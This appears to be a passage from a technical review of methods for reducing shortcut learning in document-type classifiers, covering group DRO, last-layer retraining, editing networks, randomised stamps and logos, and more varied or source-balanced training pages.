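The method requires a group label for every training example, and a label like "with a stamp" would be far too coarse for ID codes. Most RVL-CDIP pages have a code, and according to Larson and Leach, it helps a classifier partly by revealing which party produced the document and in which batch it was numbered. Finer groups would soon have too few pages. For example, only about 20 of the 20,000 handwritten training pages would have a code that doesn't start with 5.

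Such small groups are easy to memorize. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images. Even with strong weight decay, group DRO's accuracy on that group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, while the gap for the largest group was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding *C*/√*n*g to each group's loss, where *n*g is the group's size and *C* is chosen by experiment, so that training gives small groups more weight.

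### Retraining the last layer

A cheaper method needs group labels only for a small set of examples. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed these steps:

1. Train the network as usual on all the data.
2. Throw away the last layer, which turns the network's features into logits, and leave everything else unchanged.
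3. Train a new last layer on a small set in which every combination of type and cue is equally common, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.

This can work only if the network has learned the legitimate features but gives them too little weight. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on bird images whose background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the backgrounds could mislead it and 94% when the birds appeared against plain gray. The gap again shows that an erasure test is much milder than a swap test.

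They also revisited Shah and colleagues' images, which join a digit to a photograph. A new last layer could not fully recover what the photograph showed when the digit predicted the class perfectly, but it came close to the best possible accuracy when the digit predicted the class correctly 95% or 99% of the time. ID codes predict the class much less reliably than that, so a classifier trained on RVL-CDIP has probably also learned useful features of the content.

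Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, and on the face photographs from 46.9% to 88.3%. On two text datasets, it rose by 8.8 and 14.5 points. Mean accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points across the four datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues got results similar to those of group DRO with far less computation.

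In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) report less encouraging results on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, have a colored patch on the skin. For the balanced set, the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant images.

| Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
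| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues found features that respond to the lesion when it appears alone but to the patch when both are present. A new last layer can't separate the two responses, and the team's heat maps show that the model still relied partly on the patch.

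The table also shows that, after retraining, the network recognized malignant lesions much better with a pasted patch than without one. It may have learned to detect the pasting, since only malignant images had pasted patches. Anyone who balances an archive by pasting stamps onto pages should therefore paste them onto all document types.

Networks can also lose useful features before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore trained the new classifier on selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

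Larson and Leach also trained only a last layer, using linear classifiers on CLIP and SigLIP features, but they used ordinary archive pages, where the codes still predict the document type. Training the last layer on balanced data has not been tested on RVL-CDIP.

### Planted watermarks on chest X-rays

An experiment by Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, suggests that continuing to train on pages without stamps would not be enough. They assigned a symbol to each of five medical conditions and printed symbols on 90% of their training X-rays. On 90% of the marked X-rays, the symbols matched the patient's conditions, and on the rest they showed the conditions the patient did not have.

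Palepu and Beam trained one ResNet-50 on the labels and another to match X-rays with radiologists' reports, as CLIP matches images with captions. They then trained both on about 2,200 labeled X-rays without symbols. For the test, they put the symbol for a condition either on all the images that showed the condition or on all the images that didn't. The table gives the AUC for detecting the condition.

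| Network | No symbols | Symbols match | Symbols reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Labels, then clean X-rays | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Reports, then clean X-rays | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

Training on clean X-rays hardly changed how the label-trained network responded to the symbols. Relying on symbols causes no errors on images that don't contain them, so gradient descent does little to reduce that reliance. A classifier that has already learned to use ID codes would probably need training on pages where the codes don't predict the class, not just pages without codes. Larson and Leach's retrained models avoided the problem because they were trained on code-free pages from the start.

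Palepu and Beam attribute the report-trained network's better result to the reports. Aligning an image with a detailed text may give less weight to a mark the text doesn't mention. But this network also got a new last layer before it trained on the clean X-rays, while the label-trained network apparently kept the one it learned with the symbols. Giving both networks a new last layer would show how much of the advantage comes from the reports. Before training on the clean X-rays, the report-trained network also did badly with reversed symbols, so pretraining on images and text offers only partial protection.

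### Hiding parts of the page at random

Randomly hiding parts of the input during training does not require knowing which cue the network uses as a shortcut. A program can blank out a patch of the page, remove some of the words or replace their coordinates with a neutral value, so that the network has to learn from what is left.

Blanking out a random patch of the page rarely hides a small stamp completely. Suppose a page of 224 by 224 pixels has a stamp 4 pixels wide and 40 pixels high, placed 14 pixels from the right edge. A blank square of 56 by 56 pixels, placed at random within the page, covers the whole stamp less than 1% of the time.

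Even if the program hides the stamp on half the pages regardless of type, the stamp still indicates the correct type on 95% of the pages where it is visible, and the best rule still uses it there. The network gets more practice at classifying pages without a stamp, so it should do better in an erasure test, but it would do no better on a new archive with different stamps.

If the program randomizes the stamp on a share *r* of the pages, the stamp is right on a share 0.95 − 0.45*r* of all pages. Once *r* exceeds about 11%, the stamp is right less often than the wording, which is right on 90% of pages, so the best rule follows the wording whenever the two conflict.

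In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that many photographs of cartons in ImageNet, the standard set of labeled photographs, have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Accuracy still fell by 18.0 points for a network trained on images with random patches blanked out, and by 14.8 points for one trained on images with patches from other images pasted in. In a separate comparison that retrained only the last layer, adding the watermark to random training images reduced the drop in accuracy from 25.4 points to 5.8, but this method requires knowing about the watermark.

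None of these experiments hid words or coordinates, so it is unclear whether doing so would make a model like LayoutLM rely less on fixed placement. The benefit of hiding image patches probably depends on the task. When He and colleagues removed the image from a trained LayoutLMv3, its accuracy on RVL-CDIP fell from 95.4% to 57.1%, but its F1 for form reading fell by only 0.1.

### TextAdaIN: swapping feature statistics

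*TextAdaIN* is a method for text recognizers, networks that read a picture of a word. Nuriel, Fogel and Litman (2021), in *TextAdaIN*, suspected that these networks rely too much on fine local detail, such as a curvature that happens to go with the letter "f" in the training data. The method works inside the network:

1. Divide the features of each word image into five windows from left to right.
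2. For each channel and row of a window *a*, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ across its width.
3. Replace them with those of a random window *b* from the same batch of images:

*a*′ = σ(*b*) × (*a* − μ(*a*)) / σ(*a*) + μ(*b*)

The label stays the same, so the network has to read the word despite the changed statistics. The swap occurs only during training, with a probability of about 1% after each convolutional layer. When the probability was 25%, accuracy on handwritten English words fell well below that of ordinary training.

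At the best setting, accuracy on these words rose from 85.7% to 87.3%. The gain was 10 points on images with added noise and 1.2 points on images with changed perspective. This fits the idea that the network had relied on local detail, but better resistance to noise doesn't prove that it had learned a shortcut.

For page classification, the method might reduce reliance on paper texture or scanner contrast. It would probably do little to reduce reliance on an ID code, because the swap changes the overall level and contrast of the features in a window but not where the stamp is. Nuriel and colleagues tested the method only on text recognition.

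### A second network that edits out the cue

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, put an editing network in front of the classifier. One part of it, *A*, marks where to edit, and another, *R*, supplies the replacement. From an image *I*, they produce

*I*′ = *A* × *R* + (1 − *A*) × *I*

The classifier learns to label the edited image correctly, while the editor learns to make it fail. A penalty keeps the editor from erasing everything:

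penalty = max(ρ, average of *A*) − ρ

The editor is penalized only for changing more than a share ρ of the image, so its best strategy is to remove small, highly predictive regions. The classifier also receives the original images, because otherwise it stops using the cue, the editor stops removing it, and the classifier starts using it again.

They planted shortcuts in training images and tested on clean ones. In the goose-or-pelican task, guessing gives about 50%.

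| Task | Planted cue | Without editor | With editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | Colored dot | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Ten kinds of object | Position of a dot | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Goose or pelican | Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Goose or pelican | Watermark across the image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

Without a planted cue, accuracy was 75.1% on the first task and 78.9% on the second. The editor therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost to small cues, but much less of the accuracy lost to a watermark covering the whole image. On real chest X-rays, Müller and colleagues had no clean test set and relied on heat maps, where the highlighted areas moved from text in the corners toward the lungs.

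Using the method doesn't require knowing what the cue is, only roughly how large it is. In the dot experiment, the best ρ was about equal to the fraction of the image that the dot covered, and much larger values lowered accuracy.

Its main assumption is that genuine features are spread out and shortcuts are small. In documents, genuine features can also be small, such as the word "Invoice" at the top of a page. An editor with a budget of 2.5% of the page could remove both that word and a shortcut such as an ID code, and its training objective does not distinguish them. A document version would probably need a list of protected regions, such as headings.

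### Using the network's errors to find the cue

Several methods look for misleading examples among a network's own errors. Just Train Twice trains a network, gives more weight to the training images the network got wrong, and trains again. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds without group labels for the training images.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use a trained network's errors to repair it without retraining. They split its features into about ten concepts per class, such as "sea background", and calculate how the features of each misclassified image would have to change to correct the error. A concept gets a high score if the correction tends to add it to images of its class that the network missed and remove it from images that the network wrongly put in that class. Switching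 off the highest-scoring concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on the face photographs.

Both methods assume that the labels are correct. In RVL-CDIP, many of a classifier's apparent errors are pages with wrong or doubtful labels. Just Train Twice would give these pages more weight. This could strengthen the shortcut, because networks trained on the original labels rely more on ID codes. Correcting the labels first seems essential.

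### Several cues at once

Most of these experiments use a single planted cue, while a real archive has many, such as ID codes, letterheads and typefaces. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars image set to study two cues at once. Each image shows a city or country car with a background and another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images.

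The table shows how many points accuracy drops when one or both cues point to the wrong type, compared with accuracy on images distributed as in training.

| Method | Cue labels used in training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
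| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | none | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO with labels for the background only reduced the network's reliance on the background but more than doubled the loss from a misleading object. It still did better than ordinary training when both cues were misleading, so it did more than replace one shortcut with another.

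Methods without cue labels had the same problem. Training on patches from other images increased the drop in accuracy caused by a misleading background to 45.0 points. For Just Train Twice, the result depended on how long the first round of training lasted. After one pass through the data, the network's errors mainly revealed its reliance on the background, and the final network relied more on the object. After two passes, the reverse happened.

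Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, such as images with swapped backgrounds, and another layer that sets how much weight each of these layers gets. It needs no cue labels, but someone must know every kind of cue and have a way to alter it. That is feasible for stamps and logos but harder for a company's typewriters or house style.

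### When the real evidence is small

The gains also depend on how easily the network can detect the legitimate evidence. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, shrank them and placed them in the center or top right corner, on either their own background or one from another class. In the hardest images, the objects covered 6% or 14% of the area and were placed on a background from another class.

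An ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50 classified 57.6% of these hard images correctly. Retraining its last layer raised accuracy to only 59.8% and lowered accuracy on the easiest images by 2.4 points. Fine-tuning the whole network on equal numbers of all combinations gave about 62%.

Fatima and colleagues also tested a training recipe that combines random erasing with other alterations. For medium-sized objects, the recipe raised accuracy from 56.5% to 65.7% when the object was in the center of its own background, but lowered it from 27.4% to 20.0% when the object was in the corner of a different background.

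The evidence on a document page is often even smaller. On a page shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a heading such as "Memorandum" may cover less than 1% of the area and be unreadable. A new last layer can't use a word that the earlier layers didn't capture, so any of these methods may need a larger page image or OCR text to help.

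## More varied training documents

A network is also less likely to learn a shortcut if the cue predicts the document type less reliably in the training data. Adding pages from new sources can make the cue less reliable, and so can using a program to change the cue at random. Adding more pages from the same source doesn't help, because the cue appears with the same document type on those pages too.

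### Variety and quantity

If a training set contains 1,000 invoices from one supplier and 1,000 letters from other senders, a single logo separates the invoices from the letters perfectly. If the invoices instead come from 100 suppliers, with 10 from each, any one logo identifies only 10 invoices, so a network would have to learn 100 logos to do equally well.

The compression theory from the first section explains why variety matters. It adds the length of a rule to the number of bits needed to correct the rule's errors. Suppose each logo takes 500 bits to describe and the wording of an invoice takes 5,000. A rule based on the logos makes no errors on the training pages, while one based on the wording is right 90% of the time and needs 0.47 bits per page for corrections.

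| Training invoices (with equally many letters) | Cost of logos | Cost of wording | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from one supplier | 500 | 5,900 | logo |
| 10 from each of 100 suppliers | 50,000 | 5,900 | wording |
| 1,000 from each of 100 suppliers | 50,000 | 98,800 | logos |

In the last row, the archive is a hundred times larger but has no new suppliers, so memorizing the logos saves bits again. The bit counts are invented, but Marty and colleagues' experiment with a complex watermark showed the same pattern.

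Adding more training documents can still help somewhat, even without adding new designs. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, LayoutLM did better on an unseen template after training on more forms with the same two designs.

### PubLayNet and older publications

Early evidence of the limits of large but uniform datasets came from layout analysis, the task of finding and labeling the parts of a page. Naiman (2023), in *Generalizability in Document Layout Analysis for Scientific Article Figure & Caption Extraction*, started with a network trained on about 6,000 pages of old astrophysics articles. The network found figures and captions in that literature with an F1 of at least 90%, but did clearly worse on 363 pages from six publications in a collection of US government documents.

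Naiman tested whether 6,000 pages were too few by trying another network, trained on PubLayNet, a dataset of medical articles. Naiman puts its size at over a million articles, while *DocLayout-YOLO* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists 360,000 pages, all academic. Only about 3% of the articles are from before 1997.

This network also transferred poorly. It was better than Naiman's at finding figures when the predicted boxes only had to overlap the correct ones loosely, but worse at finding captions, which it had been trained to treat as ordinary text. Both networks missed figures that overlapped and captions that were set apart from their figures.

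Six publications are a small sample, and the two networks differ in design as well as training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the failure came from PubLayNet's uniformity. It does show that a very large training set was not enough to prevent the failure.

### Document domain randomization

Two years earlier, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Document Domain Randomization for Deep Learning Document Layout Extraction*, had tried training on artificial pages alone. Their idea was that if the training pages varied enough, a real page would look to the network like one more variation. They produced the pages as follows:

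1. Collect figures, tables, algorithms and equations from published visualization papers, and generate text with a program that writes nonsense computer science articles.
2. Choose the fonts, type sizes, text alignment, column spacing and distances between figures and captions.
3. Put a random number of figures and other elements in varying positions, and fill in the text around them.
4. Record the position and class of every element. The program has just placed them, so the labels are exact and nobody has to draw boxes by hand.

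An object detector trained on 15,000 of these pages achieved an F1 of 91.6% for figures and 94.3% for tables on 716 real pages from computer science conferences. PDFFigures, an existing extraction tool, scored 93.6% and 93.9%.

Ling and colleagues tested the detector on nine kinds of element in two larger test sets, one from computational linguistics and one from visualization. They measured mean average precision, which combines precision and recall, and counted a detection as correct only if its box closely matched the labelled box. Averaged over their training sets, the scores were 89% and 98% for figures and 94% on both test sets for tables. The scores for algorithms were only 34% and 42%, partly because the detector confused algorithms with reference lists, which had no label of their own in training.

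Ling and colleagues measured the margins, spacing and fonts of the test papers and generated training pages within the same ranges. When they trained on the style of one field and tested on the other, accuracy was generally lower. A training set of the same size that mixed both styles did well on both. Variety helped in this experiment, but it included the style of the test pages, so these results don't show that random pages prepare a network for an unknown source.

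### More variety with the same number of pages

The best way to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity is to vary the number of templates while keeping the number of pages fixed. No one seems to have published such an experiment for document-type classifiers, but Zhao and colleagues ran a similar one for layout analysis.

Their program cuts elements out of DocBank, a set of academic pages, and arranges them on new pages. It divides the free space into a grid and repeatedly puts an element where it fills the available space best. They pretrained the same detector on these pages or on other datasets, then fine-tuned it on M6Doc, a varied set of real documents. The last column averages the changes they report, relative to no pretraining, for seven document types such as books, newspapers and notes.

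| Pretraining pages | Number | Average change in precision score |
|---|---|---|
| PubLayNet, real pages | 340,000 | −0.2 |
| DocBank, real pages | 400,000 | +0.4 |
| DocSynth, layouts based on PubLayNet | 300,000 | −1.2 |
| LayoutDM, generated layouts | 300,000 | −1.0 |
| LACE, generated layouts | 300,000 | −0.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues' layouts | 300,000 | +0.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues' layouts | 1,000,000 | +1.8 |

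The four synthetic sets of 300,000 pages differ by up to 1.7 points, so the layouts clearly matter, but the sets differ in realism as well as variety. At this size, Zhao and colleagues' pages are also hardly better than the real DocBank pages that supplied their elements. They have a larger advantage only at a million pages. Since the program makes a new layout for every page, that larger set also has more varied layouts.

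In another test, the elements were placed at random on a million pages. After pretraining on these pages, the detector scored 69.9 on M6Doc, compared with 70.1 without pretraining and 71.1 with the full method. On a set of historical documents, random placement also did worse than no pretraining, but on a third benchmark it did slightly better. Random layouts are extremely varied, but much of this variety never occurs in real documents.

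Two studies outside document images make cleaner comparisons because they keep the number of training examples constant. In *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026), training a language model on 51 simple dialogues raised the accuracy of the fields extracted from dialogues by 5.0 points (uncertainty range 1.4 to 8.5), while training on 51 more varied dialogues raised it by 12.3 points (8.3 to 16.3). The ranges barely overlap, but each result comes from a single training run. In *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), object detection improved as the synthetic images drew on a wider range of prompts and layouts.

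Longer training may not make up for a lack of variety. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained language models on facts embedded in text templates and tested them on new combinations of facts and templates. With very little variety, some models never learned to handle them, however long they trained. The most varied data slowed learning, but the models caught up with longer training. Low variety did much less harm when a fact had the same position in every template, because the models could rely on the position. A test that kept the fact in that position would therefore not reveal that the models depended on it.

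### Synthetic templates

The survey *Beyond Human Annotation* (2026) describes the usual way to make synthetic documents, in which a template sets the structure, a program fills in the content, and other software draws the page. This can produce any number of pages from very few designs. The *DocILE 2023 Teaser* (2023) introduced a dataset with 100,000 synthetic business documents based on the layouts of 100 real ones. The older electricity-invoice system that Gómez and Sánchez used for comparison was trained on 30,000 invoices made from only six templates, which probably contributed to its poor precision on new templates.

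Some methods leave the page design unchanged. *Generating Synthetic Invoices via Layout-Preserving Content Replacement* (Bevin V, Ananthakrishnan P V and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that replaces selected text on an invoice with invented text, keeping the same fonts and layout. This could keep a model from memorizing names or amounts. But it gives a document-type classifier more invoices with the same logo and page design, like the single-supplier set in the earlier example.

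Newer generators vary the templates too. The engine described in the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) changes each template's appearance and can also compose new layouts to fit the content. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that starts from real pages its developers identified as difficult, such as pages full of tables. A model turns each page into an HTML template, and another program expands the template into many different pages. This seems a sensible way to choose what to vary, but it can only start from the kinds of page already in the collection.

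Synthetic pages also have their own regularities. In *POINTS-Reader*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to convert page images into text. They generated 200,000 pages of each of four kinds, from plain text to multi-column pages with tables. Adding the kinds one at a time lowered the error score on real documents from 0.626 to 0.510, but each addition also enlarged the training set.

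Liu and colleagues then varied the number of pages while keeping the mix the same. Performance improved up to about 800,000 pages, then got worse. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the artificial layouts, which came from templates with one, two or three columns. They haven't tested this explanation, but it fits the last row of the logo example, where a larger set with no new sources favors memorization.

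Training on real documents then reduced the error further. Liu and colleagues used the model to label two million real pages, but retraining on all of them brought the error only to 0.493. After they filtered out pages with unreliable text, tables or formulas, the error fell to 0.439.

One simple check for varied layouts is to draw the text boxes of many synthetic pages on top of each other. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) did this and found that no single layout dominated. The check would miss a repeated font or phrase, or a difference in how the document types were produced. For example, if an office trained a classifier on synthetic invoices and scanned letters, a clean white background would become a cue for "invoice". Using the same generator and the same mix of real and synthetic pages for every type would avoid this.

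### Randomizing logos and stamps

A program can also keep the real pages and change only the suspected cue. For ID codes, it could replace each page's code with the code from another page chosen regardless of document type, copy that code's position and direction, and update the OCR text to match. The code's digits and position would then no longer predict the document type.

Randomizing the codes should prepare a model better for another law firm's files than removing them, because a model trained without codes doesn't learn to ignore them. Nobody seems to have tried randomizing codes on RVL-CDIP.

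Changing a small number of pages can be enough. In the Northgate example, the logo was on 392 invoices and 8 letters. Pasting it onto another 36 letters would lower the ratio to 392/44 = 8.9, just below the wording's 9 to 1. An ideal classifier would then follow the wording whenever the two conflicted. Making the logo uninformative would take 384 pasted copies. The program should also paste some logos onto invoices, as the skin-lesion experiment suggests, and change the company name in the text.

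*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes a related approach for text, in which the developers generated 3,000 dangerous documents that looked safe and 2,500 safe ones that looked dangerous. Like Northgate's letters, these documents have surface features that suggest the wrong label.

### Several cues and faulty edits

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyzes what happens when a program randomizes some cues but not others. In one version of the theory, every cue adds its log-odds, as in the two-cue example, and randomizing a cue reduces its contribution to zero. The classifier is right on every combination of cues, provided the real evidence is intact, only if

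log-odds of the real evidence > sum of the log-odds of the cues left unchanged

The section on other sources describes three cues: a stamp (2.94), the general look of the page (2.59) and the wording (2.20). If only the look is misleading, the classifier is still right, because 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.59 = 2.55. After the program randomizes the stamp, it no longer offsets the misleading look, so the total falls to 2.20 − 2.59 = −0.39 and the classifier gets the same page wrong.

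Alavi found the same pattern on photographs of birds in which the background and a watermark both predicted the type of bird:

| Randomized in training | Worst group | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.5% | 97.3% | 91.9% |
| Background | 93.4% | 93.5% | – |
| Watermark | 85.8% | – | 86.2% |
| Both | 98.2% | – | – |

Randomizing one cue improved the network's accuracy on the worst group but reduced it when only the other cue was misleading. Randomizing stamps in training documents could therefore increase errors caused by logos, even if the classifier becomes more reliable overall.

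The edits also have to leave the real evidence intact. In another test, Alavi randomized the background but, in 5% of the training images, replaced the bird with one of the other type without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A pasted logo that covers the heading "Invoice" could do similar damage. Edits by an image generator can also fail to change the shortcut. Across the datasets Alavi tested, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

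### Moving fields without losing their meaning

Varying positions requires more care than varying stamps because position is often real evidence. On an invoice, for example, the name in the letterhead usually belongs to the sender. If a program moved names around at random on the training invoices, the model could no longer learn to use position to tell the sender from the customer.

Moving a label and its value together is safer than moving them separately, because the offset between them stays the same. A program can also shift or resize the whole page, which preserves the order of the letterhead, text and signature. These changes make exact coordinates less useful to the classifier, but it can still rely on a habitual order, such as the company name always coming first. Changing that order makes sense only if real documents vary in the same way.

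A network may not learn to use an element's position, even when that position is consistent across the training pages. Every title in Ling and colleagues' training pages was in the top 30% of the page, yet their detector labeled some section headings farther down as titles. It apparently relied more on the headings' fonts, which were similar to those of titles, than on their position.

### Sampling by source

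Collecting documents from more suppliers avoids artificial edits. Researchers working on invoices have often done this and limited how many pages each supplier contributes. *Chargrid* (2018) used 12,000 invoices, with at most six from any supplier. *Field Extraction from Forms with Unlabeled Data* (2021) used 7,664 training invoices from 2,711 suppliers, with at most five from each. *DocReader* (2021) used 1.5 million training invoices, and most templates appeared only once.

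Limiting the number of documents per sender can discard much of the training data when a few suppliers send most of the mail. The *CloudScan* (2017) dataset has 326,471 invoices from 8,911 senders. Keeping at most five from each sender would leave no more than 14% of the invoices. Giving documents from frequent senders less weight in training keeps all the pages available.

Limiting the number of pages per supplier doesn't break the link between a supplier and a document type. If an office picks five of Northgate's 400 pages at random, there is a 90% chance that all five are invoices. The logo is then less worth learning, but it still points to "invoice". To break the link, the office has to balance types within each source, for example with the weight

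weight of a page = 1 / (number of pages with the same source and type)

With this weighting, each of Northgate's 8 letters counts as much as 49 of its invoices, and the logo no longer indicates either type. The network might memorize those eight letters, as large networks did with small groups in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. New letters from Northgate would be better than repeated copies. Weighting could not help if Northgate had sent no letters.

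An archive also needs a record of who issued each page. *Business Document Information Extraction* (2022) noted that invoices come in thousands of templates, but that no sufficiently large public extraction dataset recorded which template each document used. Software could group pages approximately by appearance, as in *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025). For RVL-CDIP, it might instead group them by the formats and first characters of their ID codes. A program could use the codes to choose the training pages, then randomize the codes before training.

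### Cues that every source shares

Even balanced sampling fails if the same cue is present in every source. Suppose an accounts department puts a "received" stamp on all its invoices but not on its letters. The stamp is equally common on invoices from 1 supplier and from 100, so adding suppliers doesn't make it a less reliable cue. In the compression example, the stamp rule would take 500 bits in every row of the table and always be the shortest. The office would need pages from another department, or would have to randomize which pages have the stamp.

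Randomizing other cues doesn't solve this problem either. Alavi put eight cues on pictures of cats and dogs and randomized four of them in training. On images where only the other four cues were misleading, accuracy was 42.4 points lower than with ordinary training.

Such cues can also be hard to find by changing them one at a time. When Alavi changed one of the eight cues, the prediction rarely flipped, because the others outweighed it. A test that counted flipped predictions found none of the cues in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the network's logits found all eight. An erasure test on documents should therefore record how much the logits change as well as how often the predicted type changes.
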